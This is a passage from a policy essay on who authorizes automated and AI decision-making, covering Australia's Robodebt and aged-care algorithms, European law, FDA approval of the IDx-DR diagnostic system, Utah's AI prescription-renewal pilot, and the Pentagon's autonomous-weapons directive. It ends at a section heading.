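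The majority's test could leave people refused by software unable to appeal. Rights of appeal often apply only to "decisions", and if no official reached a conclusion about a family's claim, there may be no decision to appeal. A later court could distinguish the case, since the tax office never meant its letter to settle the interest. But a clause that treats the computer's output as the Director's own decision removes any doubt about whether a decision was made.

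### Robodebt already had an enabling clause

Since 2001, social security law has allowed the head of the responsible department to arrange for computers to make decisions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). The clause covers any decision that the head or her officers may make under that law. It was in force throughout Robodebt, an automated scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and claimed back supposed overpayments of welfare.

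Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for longer periods, often a whole year. When someone didn't supply better evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system assigns her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden that income while on benefits, so the system calculates a debt, even though every report she made was true.

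*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) reports that the scheme calculated debts for more than 400,000 people, many of them poor and vulnerable. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion or more, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. The scheme caused hardship and distress, and Chaney writes that in some cases it was linked to suicide.

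A Royal Commission found in 2023 that Robodebt had been unlawful. According to a summary of the finding by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the scheme's method, which averaged people's incomes, did not comply with the rules for calculating income. Parliament had allowed a computer to decide, but not by averaging. An official who averaged incomes by hand would have broken the same rules, though one official could not have done so 400,000 times.

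The same gap can appear when the law changes but the software isn't updated. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) describes a system that suspends and cancels payments to jobseekers. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the system's cancellations of income support had been unlawful. Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel, but the system kept canceling automatically.

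Existing law provided remedies against Robodebt, but they depended on people with modest debts and little money challenging the government. The Attorney-General's Department concedes that considerable harm can occur before such complaints stop an unlawful scheme. The Royal Commission therefore recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. But it asked the government only to "consider" these reforms, which has made it easier to accept the recommendations without carrying out the reforms.

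### Authority that the public cannot trace

The Attorney-General's Department began a consultation on the new framework in November 2024. It found 46 provisions in Acts of Parliament that authorized automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and some with none. The consultation closed in January 2025, and Brennan and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the government had published no report or recommendations since.

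The OAIC tested whether an ordinary person could find out which agencies used their powers to automate decisions. In October 2025 it searched the websites of 23 agencies that had these powers under 64 statutes. Only four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions in the information they must publish, and none of the four clearly explained how. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. The OAIC found no published policy on automated decisions at any of the 23.

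The OAIC points out that having the authority doesn't prove an agency uses it, so some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose. But outside evidence suggested that two of them were probably automating decisions, and a claimant couldn't tell which two. Members of Parliament searching the same websites would have had the same trouble, and a legislature can't sensibly revoke an authority without knowing who is using it.

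iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that in July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report, the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole government: disclosure of where agencies use automation, a human who can override high-risk decisions, and a fast right to review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, records no stage after 7 September. Bills from independent members seldom pass without the government's support.

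A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. According to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026), organizations will have to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make or substantially assist, and what personal information the programs use. A claimant may then learn that software helped refuse her claim, but not necessarily which rule it applied.

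### When an official signs and the algorithm decides

A human decision-maker may add little, as Australia's system for funding care at home shows. An assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm works out the level of funding. Formally, an official makes this decision, but the official must follow the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe, according to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Since November 2025, officials have been unable to replace a result they thought was wrong.

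The department received 834 requests for internal review in the first months, iTnews reported. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a severe report on 26 October 2026. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*. The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm was clinically accurate, so his report can't establish how many people the algorithm underfunded.

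He recommended changing the law to let assessors override the algorithm. A Senate committee asked for the same change in November, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government had already offered a stronger review of some results, and it expects to release an independent inquiry in the first half of 2027.

The arrangement fits badly with the rule on express authority. If the official makes the decision, the department can argue that the computer doesn't need authority to decide. But an official who can't reject the computer's answer is responsible for a decision she has no real power to change. The Attorney-General's Department recognized this problem in its consultation, suggesting that some software may influence a decision so strongly that it should have the same safeguards as software that makes one. A better test would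 be whether the official has the power, time and information to reach a different result.

### Germany, Finland, the EU and the UK

European rules differ on who must authorize a fully automated decision, meaning one with legal or similar effects that no human makes or confirms.

| Rule | Who has to authorize the automation | May software exercise judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act | Whoever makes the relevant statute or regulation | No |
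| Finland, 2023 reforms | Parliament in general terms, then the agency in a formal deployment decision | Only if an official has already assessed that part of the case |
| EU, Article 22(2)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation | EU or national lawmakers, who must also provide safeguards | The article doesn't address this |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Nobody specifically, for most decisions, as far as data protection law is concerned | The Act doesn't rule it out |

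Germany's rule is the strictest because it excludes any decision that leaves the authority discretion or a margin of judgment. But most welfare claims come under a separate code. Section 31a of its tenth book permits automated decisions unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and the authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss. German claimants therefore have a weaker guarantee in welfare, where a mistake can leave them without income. New Zealand's government has promised the stricter limit for welfare. Its *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) describes a bill to automate more decisions only where they are straightforward and need no discretion.

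In Finland, parliament sets the limits in a general law, and each agency must then formally decide to put a particular system into use. This would help with Australia's problem of untraceable authority, because an outsider can point to that decision and ask who made it and on what grounds. The weakness is that the agency itself judges whether its cases need individual consideration, and it saves staff time if it concludes that they don't.

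Article 22 of the EU regulation gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorization by law. A benefits office can seldom use the first two exceptions, because a claimant who needs the money isn't free to refuse. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. An algorithm like the Australian one would probably count too, even if an official signed the result.

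The UK used to have the EU's rule and loosened it in 2025. An organization may now generally make fully automated decisions if it tells people, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which would include many disability claims. British officials still need a legal power to act. For social security they have had one since 1998, when Parliament allowed a computer to make decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The 2025 change puts more of the work on the claimant, who has to notice a mistake and object to it.

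### Prohibitions that a department can waive

The US Department of Homeland Security, which handles border control and much of immigration, limits its use of AI through an internal directive. A revised version lets the chief AI officer waive the department's own prohibitions, as long as the waiver is lawful.

If the only rule against refusing an application solely because of an AI system's output were not a statute, the chief AI officer could lift it without a vote in Congress. Someone who works for the organization that wants to use the system could then remove a protection from the applicant. This resembles a developer rewriting its own safety threshold, except that an applicant for a visa or asylum can't choose another provider.

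Waivers are reasonable because nobody who writes a prohibition can foresee every emergency, and a department that couldn't make exceptions might write weaker prohibitions. Requiring a named officer to sign a waiver is also better than having staff quietly ignore the rule. But an internal rule protects applicants only while the department wants to keep it. Legislation protects them more firmly because the agency can't exempt itself.

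### How broad can an enabling clause be?

Australia's bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, fully met the demand for express authority. As introduced in May 2026, it let the scheme's chief executive use computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgment or form a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed this. The minister could also extend the use of computer programs to any other provision of the Act, and for provisions that involve judgment, only had to be satisfied that this was appropriate.

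The government argued in its explanatory memorandum that a computer could make a recommendation while a person oversaw the final decision. Brennan and colleagues reply that the bill didn't require that oversight. The chief executive could replace a wrong decision but could not delegate that power to staff, and had no duty to consider every request. If a hypothetical program made 500,000 decisions a year and got 1% of them wrong, the chief executive would have to correct about 20 every working day to fix every error. The bill stated that it did not limit other rights of review, but Brennan and colleagues suspect that it would restrict internal review in practice.

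In August the government moved further amendments in the Senate. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists a duty to explain an alleged debt and give the person 28 days to respond, a sensible precaution after Robodebt. None of the listed changes deals with automated decisions.

Parliament's approval gives a clause like this some legitimacy, because elected members can debate it and a later Parliament can repeal it. But members can't assess a system that nobody has built. The explanatory memorandum cited unfinished systems as a reason to let the minister choose further provisions later, but Brennan and colleagues argue convincingly that they are a reason to wait. An authorization for "any decision" lets whoever runs the agency choose which decisions to automate.

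A court reviewing a refusal needs to know which facts and reasons led to it. An agency can publish the rules of a simple program, but the Attorney-General's Department accepts that even programmers may be unable to explain a particular result from a system that learned from past cases. Parliament can make an official legally responsible for such a refusal by naming her in the statute, but that wouldn't enable her to explain or defend it.

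### Should some decisions stay with people whatever the legislature wants?

Brennan and colleagues would generally leave discretion to people, unless a computer would use it clearly in the claimant's favor. This exception matches the distinction at the benefits office between granting simple claims and refusing them. But granting a claim can also harm the claimant, because a mistaken payment can become a debt. Brennan and colleagues cite the national audit office's estimate that Australia overpaid pensions by A$3.67 billion and underpaid them by A$1.33 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. A legislature that lets software grant claims should also decide who pays for overpayments.

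Their main reason for preferring people is that a person can consider unusual circumstances, while fixed rules don't account for them and AI relies on patterns in past data. This is a strong objection to the fairly simple programs that Australian agencies mostly use, but it may not always hold. Recent AI models can read a long, unusual file and respond to details that no rule covers, sometimes more carefully than an overworked caseworker. If accuracy were the only reason to have a person decide, that reason would weaken as models improved.

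In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a different reason, arguing that people who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment. A caseworker could lose her own home one day, and knowing this may affect how she treats a family that is about to lose theirs. The family can also plead with her, and she has the power to change her mind. Neither point depends on her making fewer mistakes than software.

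In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against a general right to have a human decide one's case and suggests that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He has a good point about large bureaucracies, where a hurried official may give a case no real thought. Requiring a human decision for the sake of the claimant's dignity makes little sense if the official hasn't read her file.

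The case for a responsible human is therefore strongest where a refusal is severe, hard to reverse and dependent on judgment, and where the official has the time and power to disagree with the software. Evicting a family or cutting off someone's care fits this description, but most tax calculations and simple payments don't.

A legislature could still get around this by writing a rule that requires no judgment. It could replace "reasonable efforts to find work" with "ten job applications a month", which a computer could count. The new rule might be harsh on a claimant who spent the month in hospital, but legislators would have voted for that harshness openly, and voters could blame them for it. If legislators keep the phrase "reasonable efforts" and let software determine what it means, the people who build the software make the rule. Legislators are entitled to choose fixed rules over individual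 judgment, but they have a much weaker claim to authorize a system in which nobody exercises the individual judgment that the statute promises claimants.

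## How does a medical regulator authorize a device that diagnoses alone, and its later changes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, judges one finished product at a time and can require evidence of how it performs on patients before authorizing it. A legislature, by contrast, usually authorizes automated decisions in general terms, sometimes before anyone has built the system. By January 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most assist a clinician who still makes the decision, for example by marking a suspicious area on a scan. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to diagnose without a clinician also interpreting the image.

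### How the company tested IDx-DR

IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients have eye exams as often as recommended (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The system's maker, IDx, wanted primary care clinics to do the screening. A staff member photographs each eye twice, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease.

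No similar device was on the market, so IDx used the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. IDx applied in January 2018, and the FDA, which had agreed to speed up the review, decided three months later.

Abràmoff, who founded IDx, and his colleagues designed the trial with FDA advice on its goals and statistics. In 2017, ten clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training, so the test resembled real use. A professional then took better pictures of the same eyes with another camera. Three experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded these pictures without knowing what IDx-DR had reported. IDx paid for the study, but an outside company locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from the system and the results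 until the data were final.

| Measure | Threshold set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of people with the disease whom the system detects | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity: share of people without it whom the system clears | 82.5% | 90.7% |
| Usable images: share of people for whom the system gives a result | 80% | 96.1% |

The sensitivity threshold was less strict than it looks, because the researchers formally had to rule out only a sensitivity below 75%. Only 198 of the participants with analyzable results had the disease, so the plausible range for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true figure could be below 85%. The researchers also had no expert grading for 40 people, and if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. However, earlier studies of different patients had found that ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly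 detected between 33% and 73% of cases.

Unlike a frontier developer, IDx needed the FDA's agreement before it could sell the system, and it could not change a threshold after seeing a disappointing result.

### One decision for one group of patients

The FDA authorized IDx-DR, for use with one model of camera, to detect more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). If it can't produce a result, the clinic has to retest or refer the patient. A doctor still reviews the result and advises the patient, but nobody at the clinic has to interpret the photographs.

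These limits make it much easier to know what the FDA authorized. IDx-DR can't choose a treatment or begin screening for another disease. In the trial, it gave negative results to six people who had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of them had the disease. The label therefore warns doctors that IDx-DR doesn't screen for glaucoma.

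The trial showed that IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 cases, but the FDA had to judge whether that was acceptable. In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening could find a missed case, and that patients would still see an eye specialist as usual. The second reason is weak, because IDx built the system for the many patients who don't see a specialist.

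Congress gave the FDA the job of weighing such risks, so its decision rested on a legal mandate as well as expertise. Patients seem to have had little part in it, since the FDA recorded that the submission contained no specific information on their perspectives. Some patients might have preferred more false alarms and fewer missed cases, because a false alarm leads to an extra eye exam, while a missed case can lead to loss of sight. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the maker accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, and describes this as exceptional.

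The decision also made later approvals easier by creating a new category of device. Other companies could then file a shorter application, called a 510(k), showing that their product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A second retinal system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020.

### How a plan for later changes works

In 2018 IDx gave the FDA a protocol that specified how large a change to its authorized software could be before it needed a new 510(k). The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since gone through the 510(k) process more than once. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that it reused data from the original trial for a version that the FDA cleared in June 2022. A successor uses a cheaper handheld camera and only one photograph per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study that the company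 ran at eight clinics for this larger change.

Separate applications for each change suit software that changes every year or two, but a maker could retrain an AI system every few months. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan lists later changes that the maker may carry out without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises makers on writing one. The guidance applies to De Novo requests, 510(k)s and the stricter route for high-risk devices (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

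A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) has three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment (Jha, *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*). For example, the maker of a retinal screening system might want to retrain it on photographs from more clinics to reduce false alarms.

- The description would cover retraining on that kind of photograph and nothing else.
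- The protocol would specify the training data, the test and the pass mark. For example, the new version might have to detect at least 87% of cases and wrongly flag no more than 9% of healthy people, using photographs that its engineers had never seen.
- The impact assessment would set out the benefits and risks, such as fewer false alarms overall but more missed cases among people with cataracts, and how the maker would limit the risks.

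If the FDA approves the plan and the retrained version passes, the maker can release it without asking again. The plan doesn't cover a version that fails.

If the maker next wants the system to detect glaucoma, it must submit a new application, because planned changes have to stay within the device's intended use. A different disease also calls for a different trial and referral rule.

Moving from assisting a clinician to deciding alone would almost certainly require a new application too. For example, the maker of a system that highlights damage for an eye specialist might propose a plan that lets it remove the specialist once the software alone reaches 85% sensitivity. That condition is precise, but it leaves out much of what the specialist does, such as noticing glaucoma, rejecting a blurred photograph or asking about a symptom that doesn't fit. To approve the plan, the FDA would have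 to decide whether patients could do without those checks before anyone had tried it. The plan could require a full trial first, but the maker would still be the one judging whether the results justified removing the specialist.

### Who decides whether a change fits the plan?

When the FDA approves a plan, it decides once about a whole class of future versions. The maker then decides whether each new version belongs to that class. (Operators of nuclear plants may also make some changes without asking their regulator.)

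This is still better than self-certification, because the maker can't rewrite the plan without the FDA's agreement. It also benefits patients, since a company without a plan might leave a known flaw in its software for months to avoid the cost of an application.

A badly written plan can still allow changes that the FDA would have refused. Suppose a plan lets each update lower sensitivity by up to one percentage point from the previous version, in return for fewer false alarms. Five updates that each followed the plan could take sensitivity from 87% to 82%, which is below the threshold for IDx-DR. If one patient in ten has the disease, the clinics would miss 50 more cases for every 10,000 people they screen. The FDA can prevent this by measuring every version against the original device.

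The description of the changes matters as much as the pass mark. A plan that allowed "improvements in performance" would be as open-ended as a statute that lets a computer make "any decision". Even a careful description will have borderline cases, and the company has a commercial reason to decide that they fall within it. FDA inspectors can check the company's records later, but by then clinics will have used the new version on patients.

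Advance approval suits changes that the maker can measure well and reverse quickly. It is much less suited to removing a human check, because people often learn what the check was catching only after it is gone.

### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

In October 2025 Utah agreed to a gradual removal of exactly this kind. Its agreement with the startup Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. (Both sides signed it, despite the title.)

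A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. The system checks a national record of prescriptions, then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or prescribe controlled substances, and it may renew only about 190 listed medications. The service costs $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

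The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. The state later added, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the AI must show consistent safety before the second phase begins. This condition is sensible, but it lets officials decide what counts as safe after they have seen the results, whereas the FDA and IDx had settled that before their trial.

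Utah authorized Doctronic's system through a waiver, without certifying it. The state's licensing division promised not to act against the company for letting unlicensed software authorize prescription renewals, and the agreement states that this is not "an endorsement or approval" of the technology. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

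Doctronic's proposal relied partly on a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its AI's treatment plan matched the human clinician's 99.2% of the time. But the company's founders co-wrote the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription.

### What the first five months showed

The pilot went live in January 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months, when physicians were still checking every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, but the state reasonably preferred that a new system err on the side of caution.

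By these figures, every 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and about 65 of those would go through without information that a physician wanted. In the third phase, a random review of 5–10% of renewals would catch roughly three to six of the 65, after the pharmacy had received them. Most of the 65 might be harmless. In an update at about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". It also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

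The 91% is weaker evidence than the IDx-DR results. The experts in Wisconsin graded better photographs without knowing the software's answer, whereas Utah's physicians reviewed a decision the AI had already made, using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a symptom and the AI didn't ask about it, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake.

### The doctors who heard about it afterwards

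The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state in a letter to suspend the program, arguing that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient. The state refused the next day, replying that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician was checking every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. It also objected that the board should have written the letter in a public meeting.

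Officials had a legal mandate, because a 2024 statute created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets it waive rules for temporary tests. But no one asked the medical and pharmacy boards for their views before launch, when they could have raised problems that the office tried to address only later. After board members raised concerns in public, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed in May to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days.

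The same memorandum addressed Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed that neither term should apply to the renewals. Becker's reported that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard. That insurance is of little use to patients if the company can cap their damages.

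The office was less strict about medical records. It conceded that a patient's full record matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records. Its best reason was that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might otherwise run out of medicine.

### Should a state or the FDA decide?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states license the people who practice medicine. Software that renews prescriptions is a medical product that also practices medicine. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, that Utah had waived the requirements, and that the FDA had signaled it would not intervene. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the FDA had earlier called the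 matter outside its purview. But a state can't waive federal law, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves the company responsible for any federal permits it needs. Utah addressed only the state's part of the question and the FDA did not intervene, so neither has required a trial like the one IDx had to run.

Utah has a good case for approving the early stages. Most of its counties lack primary care doctors, its legislature chose to allow such experiments, and a small pilot can produce evidence that no regulator has yet. Its case for approving a wider rollout is weaker. Doctronic was already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and a company that can choose among states may start with the most lenient and cite that approval to the others. The department that oversees the pilot also deals with commerce, and its director told Politico that the program aims to support entrepreneurs.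 Utah denies having any financial interest in the outcome, but the FDA would not face questions about such an interest.

The FDA could instead decide whether the software assesses patients reliably enough, with pass marks fixed before the trial, while each state decides whether its residents may get a prescription without a physician. Utah doesn't need the FDA's approval while physicians check every renewal first, because patients keep the protection they had before. It should get that approval before the second phase, when pharmacies would receive renewals that no physician had seen.

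## Who approves autonomous weapons when the approver also wants to use them?

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, develops autonomous weapons, decides whether they may enter service, and uses them in combat. The FDA, by contrast, has no use of its own for the devices it authorizes, because it doesn't treat patients. The department's approval rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an internal order that replaced a 2012 version. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

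### Which weapons need approval

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can monitor and override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

If a soldier sees a column of enemy tanks on a screen and sends an armed drone to destroy it, the drone is semi-autonomous because she chose the column, even though it steers itself and times its own shots. If she instead tells it to search a valley for two hours and attack every tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive treats a tank model as a general class rather than a specific group. A drone that the department intends to use in both ways needs approval as an autonomous weapon. One intended only for the first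 use appears not to need that approval, even if its software is capable of the second.

The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed vehicles. Among the weapons it covers, semi-autonomous ones don't need the senior review. Neither do operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones by hitting objects such as incoming missiles. The exemption for these defensive systems makes sense because nobody has time to select each missile in a large attack. Non-lethal systems that use no physical force, such as jammers, are also exempt when they target equipment.

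### Two rounds of approval

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice, each time from three senior officials who must all agree.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets; plans for realistic testing exist; lawyers have completed a preliminary review |
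| Before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Realistic tests have assessed the weapon's reliability; operators can understand it and switch its functions off; engineers can quickly correct unintended behavior; lawyers have completed a full review |

The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. If the army later wants the drone to hunt a substantially different kind of target, or substantially changes its algorithms, the drone needs both approvals again.

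This checklist contains sensible questions but doesn't specify how good the answers must be. According to the directive, minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Suppose tests show that the drone mistakes a farm vehicle for a tank once in 200 attacks. The three officials decide whether that is acceptable, even though a farmer in the valley has far more at stake than they do. The directive doesn't require the officials to publish the figure.

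In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the review may also ask the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive it. The directive doesn't specify what counts as urgent or how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the only step at which senior officials have to sign off on the decision. Other parts of the directive would still require testing and a legal review, so a waiver doesn't let the army field an untested drone.

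### The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase "in the loop" never appears in the Defense Department's policy. The revised directive doesn't use it either, despite the common belief that the policy requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who selects the targets.

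The directive does require that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations. People can exercise this judgment well before the attack. A commander who sends the drone into the valley and decides how long it stays and which model of tank it attacks may have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody picks out a particular tank.

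This affects how far readers can rely on the Pentagon's assurances. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an official saying that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive wouldn't stop the department from changing it.

### Strict screening or an unused rule?

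Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had been through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a department official said he couldn't comment on individual weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had such weapons or was developing them.

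The lack of publicly known reviews could have very different explanations. Suppose the armed services considered 20 autonomous weapons over ten years. Engineers might have dropped 15 because they expected them to fail the review, and senior officials might have secretly rejected the other five. The services might instead have labeled all 20 semi-autonomous or defensive, so no senior official examined any of them. Or officials might have approved all 20 and classified the results.

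The second possibility is the most worrying, and the directive does not rule it out. The service that wants a weapon submits it for review if the weapon needs one, so in practice that service first judges whether the weapon is exempt. It is supposed to document that judgment and may, but need not, ask a working group for advice. The group's members are all federal employees or serving military personnel. Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about who decides when a weapon needs a review.

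The department could settle much of this by publishing four totals each year: exemptions claimed, reviews started, weapons refused and waivers granted. The totals would reveal little about any weapon's design, though a sudden rise in approvals might warn an adversary that something was coming.

The 2023 revision was probably meant to get the review used. It added a flowchart and the working group, and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into a clear procedure without imposing any major new limits. According to an analysis from the Arms Control Association, clearer requirements also show weapon developers how to win approval. A clear review is better than one that nobody can follow, but its clarity doesn't show that anyone is willing to refuse approval.

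### New doctrine, an overdue directive and a new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon didn't publish it, and the public learned of the change when Bloomberg News obtained a copy. In the new text, the Pentagon envisions a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

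The doctrine doesn't approve any weapon, and a military that never planned for future technology would be negligent. The doctrine matters because of what the weapons review may miss. Software that finds, ranks and recommends targets can be part of a semi-autonomous weapon as long as an operator makes the final selection. An operator with ten seconds to accept or reject each recommendation is in much the same position as the caseworker who signs 90 files a day. The software may effectively choose the targets without the three officials ever having to review it.

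On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) suggested that this could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The deadline was 3 September, but no public report of a new directive had appeared by early December. The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without announcing it.

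Meanwhile the department has been setting up an organization to expand its use of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is due to begin operating by October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces. A new command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

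A command like this might use autonomous weapons more carefully than scattered units would, because it could train operators properly and learn from accidents. It will also give senior officers a professional interest in having more of these weapons, while the directive gives no one a comparable interest in rejecting them.

### May a supplier refuse a lawful use?

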